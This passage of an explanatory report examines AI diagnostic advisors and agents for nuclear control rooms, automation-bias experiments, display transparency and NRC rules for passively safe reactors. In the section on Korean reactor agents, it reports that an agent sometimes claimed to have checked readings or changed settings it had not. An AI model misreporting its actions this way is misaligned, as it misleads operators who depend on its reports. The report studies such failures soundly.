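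Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* quotes Argonne as saying that the symbolic layer restricts what the language model can output, which "acts to eliminate hallucinations" (false statements that sound plausible). The design protects the diagnosis, because PRO-AID reaches it before the language model starts to write, but the test at Argonne shows that the explanation is less protected.

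### One fault, from sensor to explanation

Dave and colleagues tested the system on a loop that purifies liquid sodium. The sodium passes through a heat exchanger on its way to a cold filter and again on its way back. The facility's operators added 10°C to the reading of one thermocouple, TC 117, at the exchanger's hot outlet. About a minute later, five residuals had become large enough for the statistical test to flag. The test took that long because it needs enough data to rule out noise.

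The sensors behind each residual show how the software could single out one thermocouple of the four around the exchanger.

| Residual | Thermocouple readings it uses | After the false reading |
|---|---|---|
| R1, heat balance | All four | Mismatch |
| R2, heat transfer | All four | Mismatch |
| R3, heat transfer | A calculated value replaces TC 114 | Mismatch |
| R4 | Probably, a calculated value replaces TC 117 | No mismatch |
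| R5, heat transfer | A calculated value replaces TC 119 | Mismatch |
| R6, heat transfer | A calculated value replaces TC 116 | Mismatch |

Dave and colleagues do not list the inputs to R4, but the pattern of the others makes the table's entry likely. Of the four thermocouples, TC 117 was the only one whose omission removed the mismatch. PRO-AID matched the pattern to fault F6, a failure of that sensor.

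GPT-4 then named the right sensor, listed the readings behind each residual and explained that other faults would have produced different patterns. Its answers also had small flaws. It gave R5 and R6 the same name although they use different sensors, which may be an error in the data it received. It listed the faults it had ruled out as F1 to F4 and F7 to F9, without mentioning an F5. Asked about TC 119, a healthy sensor, it correctly concluded that the sensor was working normally, but only after writing that the readings were becoming less consistent, which suggested a fault. Flawed reasoning like this may lead an operator to doubt a correct answer, but an operator who reads only the conclusion will miss such flaws when the answer is wrong.

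This design is especially useful in a control room because it allows for the possibility that any instrument is wrong. At Three Mile Island, such software could have compared the valve light with the hot pipe, the falling pressure and the water in the containment building, if engineers had already built those relationships into the model.

It also comes closer than most AI to meeting Bainbridge's condition that if people must check a computer's decisions, the computer should use methods they can follow. An operator can work out which residuals the proposed fault should disturb and check whether those are the ones that changed. This takes time even with five residuals and four thermocouples, and a whole plant would have far more of both.

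Two simultaneous faults would be harder to diagnose, because if TC 119 had failed along with TC 117, R4 would probably have shown a mismatch too, and the pattern would no longer have pointed to one sensor. PRO-AID can give probabilities for several faults instead of a single answer, but Dave and colleagues report only the one test, with a fault already on the software's list. They did not measure whether the explanation helped anyone find the fault sooner or understand it better. Enlit World repeats the engineers' claim that the result shows the system can be trusted in complex systems, but one test with one failed thermocouple is far from enough to establish that.

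Building the physics model takes a lot of work, as building the rules of an expert system did. *Complex System Diagnostics Using a Knowledge Graph-Informed and Large Language Model-Enhanced Framework* (2025) proposes using a language model to build the diagnostic model from a system's documents, and demonstrates this on a nuclear application. The evaluation covered how well the software built the model and interpreted questions about it. If the method works for a whole plant, it removes one of the main obstacles to using such advisors. But documents describe a plant as its designers intended it, which may differ from the plant as built. At Robinson, technicians had wired a modification incorrectly, and an advisor built from the drawings would have wrongly predicted that the water supply would switch over automatically.

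### A language model on a heated test loop

*An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (Lim, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model has a larger part in the analysis. The researchers, at Texas A&M University, built a rig with three connected loops and electric heaters in place of a reactor core. They gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, the rig's temperature limits, its current readings, and forecasts from a digital twin, a simulation that runs alongside the real equipment.

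The main test was a planned increase in power from idle. GPT-4o compared the forecast temperatures with the limits and advised raising the power gradually. But it also mistook the starting point for a fault, because it compared current readings with a forecast for a different condition. It described the rig as failing to generate the required power, with heaters below their required level, when the rig was idle because nobody had raised the power yet. A crew that received such an answer might look for a fault that did not exist.

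The forecasts also had errors. For this power increase, the twin's temperatures were off by about three degrees on average, but its forecast of electrical output was 42 per cent too low, at 1,096 watts instead of 1,889. An advisor that turns a forecast into fluent advice can pass on an error that large without any sign that something is wrong.

Lim and colleagues also fed in false sensor readings, such as negative flow rates, and GPT-4o flagged them. They do not report how many false readings they tried or how many it missed. A negative flow rate looks wrong by itself, whereas the 10-degree error at Argonne was plausible and came to light only when several readings were compared. The Argonne error is more like the one at Fukushima Daiichi, where a gauge showed a believable water level that was far too high.

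### A system that also models the operator

Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing have tried to predict when the operator is likely to make a mistake. *NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes software that identifies the event from plant data, then finds the matching procedure and the screen controls it requires. A simulated operator, based on a psychological model of memory and attention, estimates how long the steps will take, and a language model estimates the chance of an error from conditions such as time pressure. A "safety gate" combines these estimates. It may let the software help with moving between screens when the risk is low, but limits it to suggestions that a person has to approve when the risk is high.

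Xiao and colleagues tried the software on a full-scope simulator of a Chinese gas-cooled reactor. It correctly identified one event, the disconnection of a generator from an electrical supply bar. They report that the simulated operator's times closely matched those of graduate students they recorded carrying out a shutdown procedure. They give the number of students as three when describing the experiment and six when discussing the results. Six fits the reported three hours of data better, since each student took 20 to 40 minutes.

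The students supplied recordings for the software to analyse. The experiment did not test whether the software's suggestions improved anyone's performance, and the researchers leave trials with active control room crews to future work.

The safety gate also has a problem that Bainbridge would have recognised. It requires human approval when it calculates that the operator is overloaded or likely to make an error, which is when that operator is least able to judge a suggestion. Requiring approval keeps the software from acting alone, but approval from someone who has no time to think adds little protection. Sending the suggestion to a colleague with a lower workload might work better. In the simulated figures, one operator had a workload score of 56, against 33 and 37 for the other two.

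Speed could be another difficulty. Xiao and colleagues report that the language model takes under 150 seconds to estimate risk in complex scenarios. An estimate that took the full 150 seconds would have used almost a third of the time the Robinson crew had before safety injection.

### Korean agents that carry out procedures

The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute has given language models access to the controls of simulated reactors. *Large language model agent for nuclear reactor operation assistance* (Lee, Cha and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agent to help operators with various tasks in a simulator. The agent is a language model that can call other programs, for instance to read a temperature or move a control rod. *LLM-Based Integrated Control Agent System for Nuclear Reactor* (Lee, Kim and Yu, 2025), a conference paper by three of the same researchers, gives results for a closely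 related system on a training simulator of a small pressurised water reactor.

A neural network does the diagnosis there, using a snapshot of 62 readings to pick one of the conditions it has learned. It recognised the faults with close to 100 per cent accuracy, and normal running with 98.42 per cent. Even at that accuracy, if the software checked a healthy plant once a minute and its errors were spread evenly, it would report a nonexistent fault about once an hour, and the crew would soon learn to discount its warnings.

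In ten attempts at raising the reactor to low power, the agent was on average 7.15 per cent faster than a person, and its times varied less. In a second test, it worked through a written procedure and asked the user to confirm each step. It sometimes reported having checked a reading or changed a setting when it had not, and acted only after the user repeated the instruction. This may be the most worrying result for a crew from any of these prototypes, because an agent that reports actions it has not taken misleads the crew as the valve light at Three Mile Island did. A crew can guard against this by reading the plant's own instruments after each step, but this takes up some of the time the agent saves.

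In the institute's follow-up study, *Empirical Evaluation of Single-Agent and Multi-Agent LLM Systems for Nuclear Reactor Control*, Cha, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o a procedure for tripping and restarting a simulated reactor. The procedure had 26 steps and 66 separate actions, and they ran it 100 times in each of two arrangements. A single agent achieved a completion rate of 66.12 per cent. A team of three, in which one agent planned, another approved the plan and a third carried it out, achieved 78.46 per cent. Cha and colleagues define the rate as the percentage of successful runs, but 100 runs can only give a whole-number percentage, so the figures may be averages of how much of the procedure each run completed.

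The runs used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, and current models might do much better, so how the runs failed is more informative than the percentages. The single agent lost track of conditions it had read earlier in the procedure and took later steps without accounting for them. The team's approving agent blocked bad plans, but sometimes the planner could not produce an acceptable one and the run stalled. Stalling is the better way for an advisor to fail because the crew can see it, but they still have to take over partway through a start-up that they have not been carrying out themselves.

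### The operator licensing examination

A language model that advises operators should know at least as much basic engineering as they do. Hwang, Lee and Alam tested whether one does in *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026), using 14 exams that the NRC gave to real candidates between 2015 and 2021. Each exam had about 50 multiple-choice questions on components, reactor theory and heat, and the pass mark was 80 per cent. The researchers chose Gemma 4 31B, an open model small enough to run on one workstation, because many plants are not allowed to send their data to an outside company.

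Without extra training, the model answered 52 per cent of the questions correctly and passed none of the papers. The researchers then trained it on 3,577 other questions from the NRC's question banks, with step-by-step explanations written by a stronger model, and let it look up passages in engineering handbooks. Its score rose to 79.77 per cent and it passed eight papers. This is close to the standard for a human candidate but not reliably above it. The researchers tested no leading commercial model, so the result shows what a plant could run on its own equipment in 2026, not the best AI can do.

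Two details matter more for an advisor than the overall score. Training raised the score on questions without a picture from 47 to 83 per cent, but the score on questions with a diagram or graph fell from 71 to 68 per cent. Operators use such diagrams to trace where water can flow. The trained model also did unusually badly on one 2015 exam paper, scoring more than 11 points below its average for that type of reactor, although the untrained model had scored only slightly lower on that paper than on most. Hwang and colleagues think the training questions had covered its topics poorly. They warn that an assistant would not become less confident when it reached such a gap. This is Endsley's point that people cannot easily tell where an AI system's limits lie.

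The examination covers only general engineering and leaves out emergency procedures. Candidates for a licence must also pass a written paper on their own plant and an operating test. A model could pass all 14 papers and still be unable to tell a coolant leak from a burst steam pipe in a plant with one broken gauge.

### What the tests covered

A crew would most need an AI advisor's help, or need to overrule its bad advice, when a fault is unfamiliar or sensors have failed.

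| Prototype | People who took part | Unfamiliar faults | Failed sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRO-AID with GPT-4 (Dave and colleagues) | Facility operators, who introduced the fault | None reported | One, with a plausible false reading |
| Heated test loop (Lim and colleagues) | None reported | None reported | Yes, with obviously false readings |
| NuHF-Claw (Xiao and colleagues) | Three or six graduate students | None reported | None reported |
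| Reactor agent, 2025 (Lee and colleagues) | A person, for comparison of speed | None reported | None reported |
| Agent teams, 2026 (Cha and colleagues) | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Licensing examination (Hwang and colleagues) | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |

None of these studies compared licensed crews with and without the advisor. They tested whether the software could do a task, which developers have to establish first, but Bainbridge's claims are about how automation affects operators. An advisor whose diagnosis is correct 99 times in 100 could make a crew safer or leave it unable to intervene when the advisor is wrong, and accuracy figures cannot show which. Two former operators did at least review the neural network that filtered alarms, at its developers' request.

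The gap in unfamiliar faults is just as important. A classifier like the Korean one can choose only among the conditions it has learned, so it may label a new fault as an old one. PRO-AID should do better, because a new fault would probably still disturb some residuals even if the pattern matched nothing on the list. The software could then usefully report a fault that it cannot identify. Researchers could test this with little effort by removing one fault from the list before introducing it.

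### Remote control at Purdue

AI has also adjusted the power of a real reactor, as a controller rather than an advisor. *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (Nuclear News, July 2026) describes a trial on Purdue University's research reactor in Indiana. Computers at Idaho National Laboratory calculated small movements of an auxiliary control rod and sent them through a cloud service in Virginia. The researchers first used an automatic control loop, then added reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, here with a model of the reactor's physics. The system kept the power steady without anyone in Indiana moving the rod by hand, and the reactor's own safety controls could override it throughout.

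The trial provides no evidence about how people use advice. Bainbridge's warning that automatic control can hide a developing fault applies to it instead.

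## Experiments with wrong or unexplained advice

The developers of these prototypes mostly measured how often the software was right. Whether a crew can still step in depends on what people do when the software is wrong, misses something or gives an answer they cannot trace. Psychologists have studied this since the 1990s as automation bias, relying on a machine's output instead of one's own checks and so missing its errors and omissions.

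Automation bias leads to errors of omission and errors of commission. A crew makes an omission error if it overlooks a slow leak because the advisor did not flag one. It makes a commission error if it shuts off a healthy steam generator because the advisor wrongly identified the generator as faulty, despite contrary readings from other instruments. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, warns that people take the absence of a warning to mean that all is well, when the aid may be unable to detect the problem. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, call people over-reliant only if they would have decided better on their own, so testing for over-reliance requires a comparison with people who have no aid.

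### One wrong diagnosis after eighteen right ones

The clearest measurement of this kind comes from *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), in which 56 engineering students learned to supervise a simulated process plant, the life-support system of a space capsule. Its valves could leak, block or stick open, and its sensors could fail. When an alarm came on, the student had to identify the fault and order the right repair. Fourteen students worked without help. The other 42 had an aid that named the fault. For some, it also listed the necessary actions or carried them out once the student agreed.

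The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. The researchers had told the students that it was reliable but not perfect, and to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. Even so, 18 of the 42 followed the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 identified the fault correctly, so it was not especially hard.

Each plant reading stayed hidden until a student clicked on it, so the researchers could see which readings each student had checked. Eleven of the 18 misled students had opened every reading they needed to discover the aid's mistake. Some may have seen the contradiction and trusted the aid anyway, while others may have looked at the numbers without taking them in. Students who caught the mistake spent longer on each reading, though perhaps only because they had already noticed a conflict. On earlier faults, the two groups had spent equally long on each reading,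 so that time did not predict who would be misled.

This is a problem for any plant that plans to rely on a rule requiring operators to verify advice before acting on it. A computer log could prove that an operator opened the right screens, but not that the operator understood them. Bainbridge made a similar point about written logs.

The aid still helped overall. Students with the aid correctly diagnosed almost all of the first 18 faults, while those without it diagnosed about 91 per cent. Over all 19 faults, this works out at roughly 0.4 wrong diagnoses per student with the aid and 1.7 without it.

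With only 42 students, the true share who would follow such a mistake could plausibly be between 29 and 58 per cent. Earlier experiments on a similar task found shares from 21 to 75 per cent. In those experiments, students who had never seen the aid fail during training were more likely to skip checks.

Students were about equally likely to follow the wrong diagnosis whether the aid only named the fault (6 of 14), also listed actions (7 of 14) or offered to carry them out (5 of 14). These groups are too small to rule out a real difference. Manzey and colleagues describe an older experiment in which the type of aid did matter. Pilots flying in icy conditions did worse with wrong advice than with no advice, especially when the aid recommended an action as well as identifying where the ice was.

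### Computerised procedures that gave the wrong step

Professional crews know their plant far better than students know a task they have just learned. The NRC's *Integrating Digital and Conventional Human-System Interfaces* (2002) describes five crews from the Beznau plant in Switzerland using new procedure software in a full-scope simulator. The software read the plant's instruments, checked whether each step's conditions were met and showed the supervisor what to do next. In three cases it recommended the wrong action.

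| Event | What the software indicated | Why this was wrong | How the crew found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burst steam pipe | Keep safety injection running | A reading had to be steady or rising, but it was falling slightly because the plant was cooling | The shift engineer looked at other displays and the panel instruments |
| Small coolant leak | Release steam to cool the reactor | The software averaged the cooling rate over an hour, although the reactor had begun to cool faster | The operators at the controls looked at the recent trend |
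| Small coolant leak with a failed power sensor | Respond to a chain reaction that had not stopped | The software used the failed sensor's reading | The crew saw no need for the boron that the procedure required, and checked other readings |

The crews overrode the software all three times. In the first case they stopped safety injection, much as the Three Mile Island crew had cut it back. But they first checked that the reactor no longer needed it, and they agreed to restart it if necessary. Being willing to overrule automation is therefore useful only if operators know enough to judge when to do it.

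Three successes out of three are too few to give a reliable detection rate. An instructor said that other crews in the same cooling situation had followed the software, and the training manager knew of a crew that had followed an inappropriate step. The events were familiar and fairly simple, and the crews were in their first week of simulator training with the software, when they may have been unusually wary of it. The mistakes came from applying the written procedures literally, so paper versions could have led to the same steps.

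Someone other than the person reading the software usually caught the mistakes. While the supervisor worked through the procedure, the other operators watched the alarms and panels, and the shift engineer kept track of the overall situation. A shared AI diagnosis could weaken this protection.

A correct display can also leave someone uninformed. In one run, the operators at the controls noticed a burst steam pipe and closed the main steam valves, but did not tell the supervisor. By the time the software reached its check for such a break, the readings were normal again. The supervisor never learned during the exercise that a pipe had burst, but the shift engineer, who arrived later, worked it out from the alarm history and the panels. No harm followed, because the operators had already dealt with the break.

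*Operator Response to Failure of a Computerized Procedure System* (Taylor, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2016 pilot study at a training simulator. Researchers deliberately made the software fail to see how operators responded. They tested failures of its automatic evaluation of steps, failures of its place-keeping, and a complete stop. The first is the closest to a wrong AI advisor, because the software keeps running. The pilot was exploratory and was meant to help choose topics for larger studies.

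### Licensed operators with false instruments

False instrument readings can also mislead a crew. Adams, Murchison and Bruneau (2019), in *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant*, studied this at Idaho National Laboratory with two licensed operators, one supervising and one at the controls. The researchers altered the displays, as an attacker might, so that some readings stayed normal during a leak. In one type of scenario, a relief valve stuck open, and in the other, two valves opened over 20 seconds and let reactor coolant into a system not built for such high pressure. The operators faced each type once with true readings and twice with false ones. The researchers mixed in other faults so that the pair would not learn what to expect.

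The core had enough cooling in every run. False readings did not significantly change the operators' ratings of their workload or performance. The operators noticed that some readings did not fit the actions they had taken. After one scenario they joked that it could be a cyberattack, and another reminded them of Three Mile Island.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. Only one pair of operators took part, and automatic safety systems helped them keep the core cool. The runs with true readings came first, when the pair still had trouble finding the right panels. That may have hidden any extra workload from the false readings. Adams and colleagues did not report how many false readings the operators identified.

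How the operators worked is more informative than their scores. On the first day they tried to diagnose each fault, but later they just followed the procedures. They said this was more realistic because crews in a real plant stabilize the reactor before diagnosing the fault. A crew that works this way can keep the core cool for a while without knowing what is wrong, so a mistaken diagnosis from an AI advisor would do less damage early in an accident. This protection is limited because the procedures also depend on instrument readings and someone eventually has to find the fault.

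A false reading also differs from wrong advice because it may conflict with the surrounding instruments and so be noticed, whereas a wrong diagnosis can come with an explanation that seems to reconcile the readings.

### Aids that were mostly right

In other nuclear experiments, working aids have usually improved diagnosis. *Effects of Using a Diagnostic Rule-Based Expert System* reports that nuclear operators at Halden made better diagnoses in 1991 with DISKET, a Japanese expert system.

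*A laboratory evaluation of a human operator support system* (Sassen, Buiël and Hoegee, 1994) compared operators of a simulated nuclear plant with and without diagnostic software. Those with the software did better when several things failed at once and when they met faults they had not practised. This is evidence that advice can help with unfamiliar problems as well as familiar ones. But the software's developers may know a fault well even when it is new to the operator, and a fault that is new to both is a harder case.

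In *Experimental Approach to Effect Estimation of Decision Support Systems* (2007), Lee and Seong asked 17 graduate students in South Korea to identify leaks and broken pipes on a simple simulator. Without help, the students made an average of 0.88 diagnosis errors in eight events. A list of possible faults, with the symptoms to expect from each, reduced this to 0.65. A better alarm display, which offered no diagnosis, reduced it to 0.59, and both together reduced it to 0.47. Clearer plant information therefore helped about as much as advice, while leaving the reasoning to the student.

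*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes a similar experiment in which 32 graduate students chose procedures for abnormal conditions in a nuclear plant. With a support system, they made fewer wrong decisions and reported less mental effort.

No published experiment appears to have given licensed nuclear crews a series of wrong AI diagnoses and counted how many they caught. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025) compared the heart rate, skin response and pupil size of 41 participants who did control room work with or without AI support. These measurements can indicate strain, but not whether anyone caught a wrong answer. Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, observe that AI diagnosis has become accurate, but that researchers have paid little attention to how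 operators should receive the results. The NRC acknowledges that much of its human factors guidance for control rooms rests on research from aviation, defence and other fields.

### What doctors do with wrong advice

Medicine has the most controlled research on wrong advice, and Stein summarises it for nuclear specialists. In a large American study of clinicians diagnosing written cases, accurate AI advice raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, and systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. In another experiment, junior doctors' accuracy in reading heart traces fell from 57 to 48 per cent when they used software that the researchers had made inaccurate.

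Several medical studies recorded doctors' answers before and after they received advice. In 6 to 11 per cent of cases, doctors changed a right answer to a wrong one. These changes are better evidence of persuasion than a low final score, because the doctors had the right answer before the advice.

Experts are also prone to automation bias, though less than beginners. In one set of flight simulator experiments, pilots said they would not shut down an engine because of a false automatic alert, then did so when one appeared. Interviews in which operators promise to check an AI advisor are therefore poor evidence that they will. Stein also cites research in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems the automation had failed to flag. A reactor crew may do better if its members look at different instruments, as the Beznau crews did.

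These studies are an imperfect guide to reactors because clinicians who read a written case cannot order another test or watch how the patient responds. A reactor crew can take an action and see whether the plant responds as it should if the diagnosis is right, which gives the crew more chances to discover a mistake.

### Making automation visible at Halden

The standard remedy is transparency, which here means making the automation's workings visible. Specialists in computer networks and remote handling use the word in nearly the opposite sense, calling a system transparent when users no longer notice it (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020, *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*). Emails between the developers of the Boeing 737 MAX and the regulator show that the developers deliberately made the aircraft's automatic control function transparent in this second sense, keeping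 it out of pilots' view.

Skraaning and Jamieson's *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019; in print 2021) reports three full-scope simulator experiments on whether making automation visible helps licensed crews. In the first two, displays showed what interlocks, controllers, limitations, protections and automatic sequences were doing to individual parts of the plant, and the crews appeared to perform better as a result. In the third, software took control of the plant to carry out procedures, and separate displays presented it as an agent with a task of its own. The researchers did not find the benefits in that experiment.

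The first two experiments partly address Bainbridge's concern that automatic control hides developing faults. In the earlier example of a leak hidden by a controller, a display showing that the controller was compensating more than usual would have made the leak visible.

Skraaning and Jamieson warn developers not to assume that the same principle works for agent-like automation, because the third experiment did not repeat the earlier results. The experiment cannot show why, because it differed from the others in what the software did, how much control the crew gave up and how the displays looked. One possible reason is that an operator can compare a controller's target with the plant at a glance, but to understand an agent must follow its past steps, current conditions and next move while also watching the plant.

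An AI advisor does not operate equipment, so none of the three experiments tests one directly. But its display would probably resemble the agent's more than the controller's, because it would show reasoning as well as the state of a valve.

Much of the work on displays for agents follows a model from US military research. The model recommends showing information at three levels, first the agent's goals, then its reasoning, then the outcomes it predicts. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed the tests of this model and found that performance improved in some experiments but not in others, and that effects on situation awareness were small or absent. Researchers had also assigned the same kind of information to different levels, which makes their results hard to combine.

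### Showing the aid's reasoning

A later, larger experiment, reported in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), used the same levels. In it, 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. An aid recommended one of the two and was wrong a quarter of the time. For half the missions, students saw how the aid weighted speed, fuel and the risk of discovery. For the other half, they also saw the conditions it had taken into account and the results it predicted.

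With the fuller display, students accepted right advice more often, decided faster and found the work easier. They did not reject wrong advice any more often, and they became more inclined to agree with the aid whether it was right or wrong.

The fuller display contained the evidence students needed to spot wrong advice. For example, if the aid had left out rain on a vehicle's route, the map showed a rain symbol but the aid's graph did not, so a student could have found the mistake by comparing the two. The researchers made such an error a less certain sign of wrong advice by also including one, too small to change the answer, in the graph in a tenth of the missions with right advice. Students also learned after every mission whether the aid had been right, which a reactor crew would rarely find out so soon.

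Some students also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they had learned meant 90 or 60 per cent. When confidence was lower, they rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the right advice, so the labels brought no overall gain. In a control room, such labels would help least with faults outside the advisor's training, where its confidence might stay high.

The paper also describes an experiment in which people used aids whose reliability they knew. Showing more of the aid's reasoning helped them reject wrong advice from a less reliable aid, but not from a highly reliable one. This is discouraging for reactors, because a plant would install only an advisor that was usually right.

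Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, found a similar increase in agreement on a simulated ship-steering task. People who learned beforehand which factors an imperfect aid used followed it more, and they avoided collisions better because the aid was mostly right.

Showing people the actual situation may help more than showing them the aid's reasoning. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) reports an experiment that cut an AI's accuracy at judging a trajectory from 100 to 60 per cent. Participants tended to agree with the AI even when it was wrong. Giving them information about the state of the world reduced this tendency but did not eliminate it. This is consistent with the results from the Halden displays that showed crews the plant's components, although the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

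### Fluent explanations

None of these experiments gave licensed crews an explanation written by a language model. The nearest evidence on whether explanations expose errors comes from the American study of clinicians. Their accuracy fell by 9.1 points when the biased AI's advice came with an explanation and by 11.3 points when it did not, but the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant. Stein concludes that current explanations are not a dependable safeguard.

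Counting how many people accept a wrong answer does not explain why they accept it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) classifies earlier experiments by whether they measured doubt, checking or reliance. One experiment tested wrong predictions with explanations on people solving mazes, and another tested wrong language-model answers to law school admission questions. The paper classifies both as measuring only reliance. Unlike the click records of Manzey's students, their results therefore cannot show whether people had looked at the contrary evidence.

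On present evidence, a fluent explanation is more likely to increase agreement than to expose a mistake. It is more likely to help if it includes a reading that would prove the diagnosis wrong. For example, "If this is a leak, water should be collecting in the containment building" gives operators an instrument to check, which may show that the advisor is wrong, whereas "The readings are consistent with a leak" gives them little to test. Argonne's diagnostic software already produces the information needed for such predictions, because each fault on its list should disturb a known set of readings. Nobody has yet shown that crews catch more errors with this kind of explanation.

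### A worked example with invented numbers

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the rate at which crews catch the advisor's errors matters so much. Suppose one fault in a hundred is novel. Crews without an advisor misdiagnose 10 per cent of familiar faults and 30 per cent of novel ones, while the advisor is wrong on 2 per cent of familiar faults and 50 per cent of novel ones. Crews always accept right advice, and when they catch wrong advice they find the right answer.

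If crews catch 70 per cent of wrong advice, they miss 30 per cent, so their error rate on familiar faults is 30 per cent of 2 per cent, or 0.6 per cent. The other figures are calculated the same way.

| | Errors on familiar faults | Errors on novel faults | Errors on all faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew without the advisor | 10% | 30% | 10.2% |
| Crew that catches 70% of wrong advice | 0.6% | 15% | 0.7% |
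| Crew that catches 30% of wrong advice | 1.4% | 35% | 1.7% |

With the advisor, even the crew that catches only 30 per cent of wrong advice cuts its overall error rate from 10.2 to 1.7 per cent, but it does worse on novel faults. Judged only by the overall rate, the advisor would look like a great success. A trial with 100 randomly chosen faults would include just one novel fault on average.

Over 10,000 faults, the advisor would prevent about 851 errors on familiar faults and add five on novel ones. It would leave the plant worse off only if an error on a novel fault did more than about 170 times as much harm as one on a familiar fault. That is conceivable, because automatic protection and practised procedures cover familiar faults best, and many misdiagnoses of small faults do little harm.

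With these numbers, a crew has to catch at least 40 per cent of wrong advice on novel faults to do as well as it would alone. That figure is optimistic, because a crew can realise that the advice is wrong without knowing the correct diagnosis. If crews that reject the advice then misdiagnose 30 per cent of novel faults, as they would without an advisor, they need to catch about 57 per cent of the wrong advice. They may also find it harder to catch wrong advice on a novel fault than on a familiar one, because they know less about what readings to expect. A catch rate measured on familiar faults could therefore make the advisor seem safer than it is.

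### Catching more of the errors

Hunter and colleagues propose reliance drills, in which an organisation deliberately gives people mistaken AI advice and checks whether they notice. They use healthcare as their example and argue that such drills should become routine. For a reactor crew, the drills would have to include unfamiliar faults, because failing to notice bad advice does the most damage there. Stein reports that aviation training reduces automation bias more when pilots experience deliberate failures than when instructors only warn them, though it does not remove the bias. He also cites experiments in which people who felt personally accountable made fewer errors of both kinds, while having to follow a procedure did not offer the same protection.

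Software might also catch some of the advisor's mistakes. Shin and Lee, in *An Approach to Establishing Operator Trust Through an Explainable Diagnostic Model*, argue that operators need enough information to judge for themselves when a diagnosis is wrong. Shin, Bae and Lee (2025) later trained a second model to check the diagnostic model's output. After the main model diagnoses an event, a mathematical method traces which readings contributed most to the diagnosis. The second model flags the diagnosis if that pattern differs from the one it has learned is normal for the event.

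Shin and colleagues tested this approach on simulator data but did not measure how crews would respond. A flag could be especially useful with a novel fault, when the main model may diagnose a familiar fault for unusual reasons. But a second model trained on the same simulator could share the first one's mistakes, and operators might come to treat the absence of a flag as proof that the diagnosis is right. Even from a correct flag, operators would learn only that they should distrust the advisor, and they would still have to find the fault themselves.

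## Reactor designs and rules that reduce the need for intervention

The danger of leaving a crew without good advice depends largely on how long the plant can safely run or cool itself without intervention. The Robinson crew had only minutes, but engineers have designed some newer reactors to stay cool for days without operator action. If a plant can do that, it matters much less whether automation has left its operators out of practice.

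### Three days without an operator

Passive cooling uses gravity, evaporation and the tendency of hot water to rise, instead of pumps. The AP1000, a large pressurised water reactor from the American company Westinghouse, is a licensed example, and two of them run at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Its designers claim that after an accident it can cool its core for 72 hours without operator action or AC power.

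When the pumps stop, hot water rises from the reactor into tubes that run through a large tank of cool water inside the containment building. The water in the tubes cools, becomes denser and sinks back to the reactor. After some hours the water in the tank begins to boil. The steam condenses on the inside of the steel containment shell and runs back into the tank, while the heat passes out through the steel. Water from a second tank, on the roof, flows down the outside of the shell and evaporates into a rising current of air.

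The three days follow roughly from the reactor's decay heat and the size of the roof tank. The reactor produces about 3,400 megawatts of heat at full power. If decay heat averages 0.8 per cent of that over three days, the water outside the shell has to remove about 27 megawatts. Warming a kilogram of cool water and evaporating it takes about 2.6 megajoules, so the tank loses roughly 10 kilograms a second, or 2,700 tonnes in three days, which is close to its capacity. People then have to refill it, but they have had three days to prepare.

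Valves still have to open to start the flow. In the AP1000, the valves that start the first stage open if they lose power or compressed air. At Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1, the isolation condenser's valves closed when power was lost.

The AP1000 operators at Vogtle hold ordinary licences because the NRC licensed the plant under rules that assume every reactor needs a crew to keep it safe. A newer set of rules drops that assumption.

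### Two classes of plant

Part 53 of Title 10 of the US Code of Federal Regulations sets out a way to license advanced reactors. It is optional and took effect on 29 April 2026, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells in *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path*. Part 53 divides plants into two classes, defined in the eCFR's *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements* (2026). A "self-reliant-mitigation facility" can limit the consequences of an accident without help from its operators. Every other plant is an "interaction-dependent-mitigation facility".

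To count as self-reliant, a plant must meet five criteria, which appear in the eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* (2026):

- The plant meets the safety limits without relying on anyone to act after an event.
- The risk assessment reaches the same result for the events it analyses.
- The designers have not made any safety function depend on a person.
- The plant's response relies only on features that credible human mistakes cannot disable, and that nobody has to work by hand when equipment fails.
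- Adequate backup protection does not depend on any important human action.

The fourth criterion is especially demanding because it covers operators' wrong actions as well as their failures to act. A conventional pressurised water reactor would probably fail it because its crew can reset safety injection and stop the pumps, as the Three Mile Island operators did when they cut back the flow.

In its replies to comments on the draft rule, the NRC (2026) said that the class depends on whether safety relies on the operator, not on how autonomous the plant is. One commenter wanted "digital software/controls" to count as a way of meeting the fourth criterion. The NRC refused because it wanted very robust protection, such as inherent design features. A designer therefore cannot make a plant self-reliant just by having software do the operators' work. An AI advisor would do even less to qualify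 a plant, because it leaves every action to a person.

Another commenter objected that the draft seemed to require every layer of protection to work without people. The NRC changed the wording to let operators add a layer of protection, as long as the plant does not need that layer.

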